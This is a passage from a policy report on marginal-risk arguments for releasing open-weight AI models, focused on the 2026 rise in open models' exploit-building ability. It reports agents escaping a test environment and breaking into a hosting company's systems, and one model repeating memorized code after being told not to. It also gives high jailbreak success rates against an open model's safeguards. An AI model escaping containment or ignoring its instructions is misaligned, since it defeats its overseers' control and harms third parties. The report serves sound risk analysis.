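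For misuse, the argument holds only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Moving from a closed service to an open model can be particularly hard, because the user may need more computing power and technical skill. Switching between two open models of similar size should be easier, so the argument is stronger for a developer deciding whether to release another open model than for a company deciding whether to weaken the safeguards on a closed one.

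GovAI also doubts that companies can judge their rivals' capabilities and safeguards accurately. This is less of a problem with open models, since anyone can download and test them. But some harms grow with the number of users, regardless of what other models are available. If a second company lets its chatbot give dangerous health advice, more people will receive such advice, even if the first company's chatbot is just as bad.

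Even if every comparison were perfect, nobody could end up responsible for the total harm. GovAI gives the example of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, so that mine's marginal contribution was zero. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

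Meta's February 2025 policy has a similar weakness. Under it, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if either of two models were enough on its own to cause the catastrophe, neither would be critical. GovAI says it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

OpenAI attaches more conditions. The marginal-risk section of its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*,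 published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, keeps the earlier policy as the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic has changed its position further. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. From October 2024, however, the policy allowed it to consider lower safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In a rewrite that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

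The July 2026 version uses both kinds of baseline. To decide whether a model could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. To decide whether to go ahead with a model, it may also consider the risk that other developers' models already pose. If it relies on that argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These rules make it harder to use a marginal-risk argument without scrutiny, but they don't limit the total risk it could justify.

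GovAI worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its commentary on the February rewrite, that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. On balance, though, it thought a company should be honest about its constraints rather than maintain commitments it would not follow in practice.

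## What happened when open models became good at hacking?

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. Two and a half years later, anyone could download a model that built working attacks almost as often as the best closed model from that spring. Hacking is therefore a good test of both the framework and the objection to it.

The 2024 rating had reasonable grounds. Attackers already had good tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. Defenders could run the same tools on their own systems and fix the flaws first. The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for flaws. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because looking for flaws is ordinary security work and a developer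 can't easily tell a defender's request from an attacker's.

The rating depended on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The rating also covered only finding flaws. The paper warned that researchers often lump different hacking threats together, and said that writing malware, for example, needs its own analysis. An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do harm, such as taking over the computer. In 2026 open models improved much more at building exploits than at finding flaws.

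### How far open models trailed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic kept the model closed and gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.

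Researchers measure how far open models are behind by their capability lag, the time they take to match what the best closed models could already do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had been 6 to 10 months. The estimate, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, comes from two kinds of test:

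- Seventy short tasks covered skills such as finding flaws, exploiting websites and breaking codes. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older.
- In longer simulations, a model that already has a foothold in a network tries to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

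AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. They also have no active defenders and no penalty for a model that sets off alarms.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also shows that the model was well behind Mythos Preview. One test, ExploitBench, measures how powerful an exploit a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, they scored 39% and 66%.

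The gap was much smaller for finding flaws. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 was on a par with leading US models at investigating security problems and discovering vulnerabilities. The next day, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had closed the gap, but this was slightly premature for exploits.

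Later estimates disagree about whether the lag kept shrinking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, about four months behind leading US systems. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated the lag at six to seven months. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months on its index of general ability, so open models may be further behind in hacking than in other skills.

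### What GLM-5.3 could do

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Z.AI's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, gives these results from hacking tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | GLM-5.3 (open) | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
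| ExploitBench: building exploits | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploitation tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |

Z.AI wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected". The company had trained the model in simulated environments to find flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.AI had not intended the much larger gains in building exploits.

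This is strong evidence for the critics' point about permanent release. People assessed GLM-5.2 in June, and about two months of further work then more than doubled its score on ExploitBench, without a new base model. Z.AI did that work with far more expertise and computing power than most criminals have. But GLM-5.2's weights were public, so another well-resourced group could have trained it further without telling anyone.

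Other organisations' tests broadly support Z.AI's figures. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026). AsiaOne reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

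Irregular also found, in separate tests, that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the researchers had told it not to. This is a reason for caution about test scores, because a model that has memorized a published solution can score well on a known flaw and still do poorly on a new one.

### The answer against each baseline

The framework's first step is to identify the threat, and for GLM-5.3 it makes sense to treat finding flaws and building exploits as separate threats. The tools and defences of 2024 were still available. Attackers could now also use GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, while Glasswing's members had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws since the spring. How much GLM-5.3 added depends on the baseline it is compared with.

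GLM-5.3 added a lot compared with web search. A search engine can find a description of a flaw, but somebody still has to write the exploit. GLM-5.3 could often write it and, in simulations, use it to move through a network. The risk from hacking is also easier to assess than the risk from biological weapons, because a model can carry out much of a hacking attack itself, which makes testing the model alone more informative. In biology, researchers have to estimate how much a model helps a person who must then do laboratory work.

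How GLM-5.3 compares with closed models depends on the closed models' safeguards. The best closed models were more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, although GLM-5.3 faced somewhat different scenarios. But criminals could not simply sign up for these models and use them without restrictions. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors.

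Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. But the finding about weak safeguards is consistent with government tests of earlier open models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. An attacker who downloads the weights can also remove the refusals.

GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3, an earlier open model, by less than 5 points at finding flaws but by 22 points at building exploits. An analyst who reused the 2024 category, automated vulnerability detection, could reasonably have concluded that the new model added little, and would have missed the large increase in exploit building. An assessment repeated for a new model therefore also needs an up-to-date description of the threat.

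The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline matters here too. According to Z.AI's figures, the best open model's ExploitBench score rose by 8 points with Kimi K3 in July and by another 22 with GLM-5.3 in August, a total increase of 30 points from GLM-5.2 in June.

UK AISI and CAISI had tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published its weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model never achieved arbitrary code execution (the ability to run any code on the target), which is the most serious outcome on ExploitBench. The most capable closed models achieved it for an average of 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, so the institutes judged it able to attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it initial access.

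When GLM-5.3 was announced, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited Kimi K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat". Critics of the framework warn about this kind of inference. The result was only weeks old, but Kimi K3 scored far lower than GLM-5.3 on the same test.

### Can defenders keep up?

The framework's fifth step is to assess how easily defences could improve. Z.AI argued that its own models would help improve them. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* quotes the company as saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". As part of its staged release, Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks, though it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them afterwards.

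Two weeks is enough time to check a model's safeguards and fix some urgent flaws, but it is a short time for the many organisations that run the affected software, because they have to wait for a fix and then install it.

One incident in 2026 supports Z.AI's argument. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, guardrails stopped leading US models from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2. The case weakens the assumption that defenders will always have better access to the best tools. Defenders inside Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview, but safeguards meant to stop attackers could block other defenders. The incident also shows that closed models are not a harmless baseline, since the models that broke in belonged to OpenAI.

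Another argument for openness is that it prevents a mass concentration of power. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk...* (2026), Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, calls this the clearest case for open models. She was lead author of the 2023 GovAI paper that urged caution about releasing highly capable models. Her argument is a reason to accept some marginal risk, but it does not imply that the risk is small.

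Companies' positions were also mixed. OpenAI was among more than a hundred companies that signed a letter supporting open models that summer. Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). Yet a few weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch of GLM-5.3.

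Moonshot tried to reduce the risk during training. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. Moonshot published the weights in early November.

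A likely explanation is that hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. The development of GLM-5.3 is consistent with this, since the model became better at building exploits than its developer had aimed for. Removing specialised material may work better in areas such as virology, where less of the dangerous knowledge comes with commercially useful skills.

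### The attacks of autumn 2026

High test scores do not show how much damage people have done with a model. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to AI models. The NCSC judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

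Attack methods that security staff have known for years can still add to the risk if they become cheaper to use, because attackers may make more attempts. If the chance of success and the damage from each success stay the same, three times as many attempts would cause three times as much harm.

It is harder to say how much of the rise was due to open models. It began within weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing alone does not show that GLM-5.3 caused it. Attackers' tools and closed models were also improving. Researchers from the security company Dream had already found open-source AI agents involved in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August, before those weights were public. That evidence is also ambiguous, because an open-source agent is a program that can run on a closed model as easily as on an open one.

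The marginal risk of open models also depends on whether attackers can buy resold access to closed ones. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with open models, but would have carried out 60 of them with resold access if open models hadn't existed. The marginal risk of open models is then 40 attacks. If closed-model companies shut down the resellers, all 100 attacks would depend on open models, and the marginal risk would rise to 100 even though the open models hadn't changed. To estimate marginal risk properly, investigators would need to know which models attackers used and what they would have done without open ones.

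The evidence from late 2026 indicates that open models helped some attackers work faster and more cheaply, and that at least one was much better at building exploits than any earlier open model. Nobody has shown that they caused a kind of attack that ordinary defences could not stop. The 2024 assumption about the balance between attack and defence looks much less safe than it did, but the attacks the NCSC described do not refute it.

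### Closed models as an early warning

The capability lag partly addresses the worry that each assessment comes too late. If open models match closed ones after a few months, a test of today's best closed model is also a rough forecast for open models. Analysts can run the six steps on the closed model as if its developer were about to publish the weights, and governments can act on the result before anyone releases a comparable open model.

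Predicting from the lag would have worked well in 2026. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so a lag of 4 to 7 months implied that an open model would match it between August and November. GLM-5.3 came close in August, scoring 54% on ExploitBench against 57% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's test, although the two tests used somewhat different methods. In July, AISI had described the lag as preparation time for defenders, but warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

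Some defenders did use the time. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That number overstates how much safer people became, because finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's owner has fixed it and users have installed the update. Organisations outside the programme could also benefit from the warning. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. If the NCSC is right about the attacks it saw in the autumn, most of that preparation was ordinary security work that did not require access to Mythos Preview.

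The length of the warning is uncertain, since the recent estimates range from four to seven months. The warning covers only abilities that closed developers or governments test for and disclose. It would disappear if an open developer took the lead, or if a closed developer kept its best model secret while open developers caught up.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues against banning open models now, partly because the author thinks closed models will stay about six months ahead, which would leave time to prepare for dangerous open ones. For hacking, the author also expects governments to step in after criminals have caused billions of dollars in losses but long before the internet collapses, and so thinks a ban can wait. The author accepts that this sounds callous, but thinks a campaign for an early ban would fail and use up political goodwill.

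A ban imposed after an attack would stop the next release, but criminals would still have the model that caused the damage. The strategy is therefore safest where defenders can fix flaws after an attack and the losses are mostly financial. The author concedes that it is riskier for biological weapons. Attempts at bioterrorism are so rare that AI could go from making attacks slightly deadlier to making them vastly deadlier before anyone tried one, so there would be no smaller disaster to serve as a warning.
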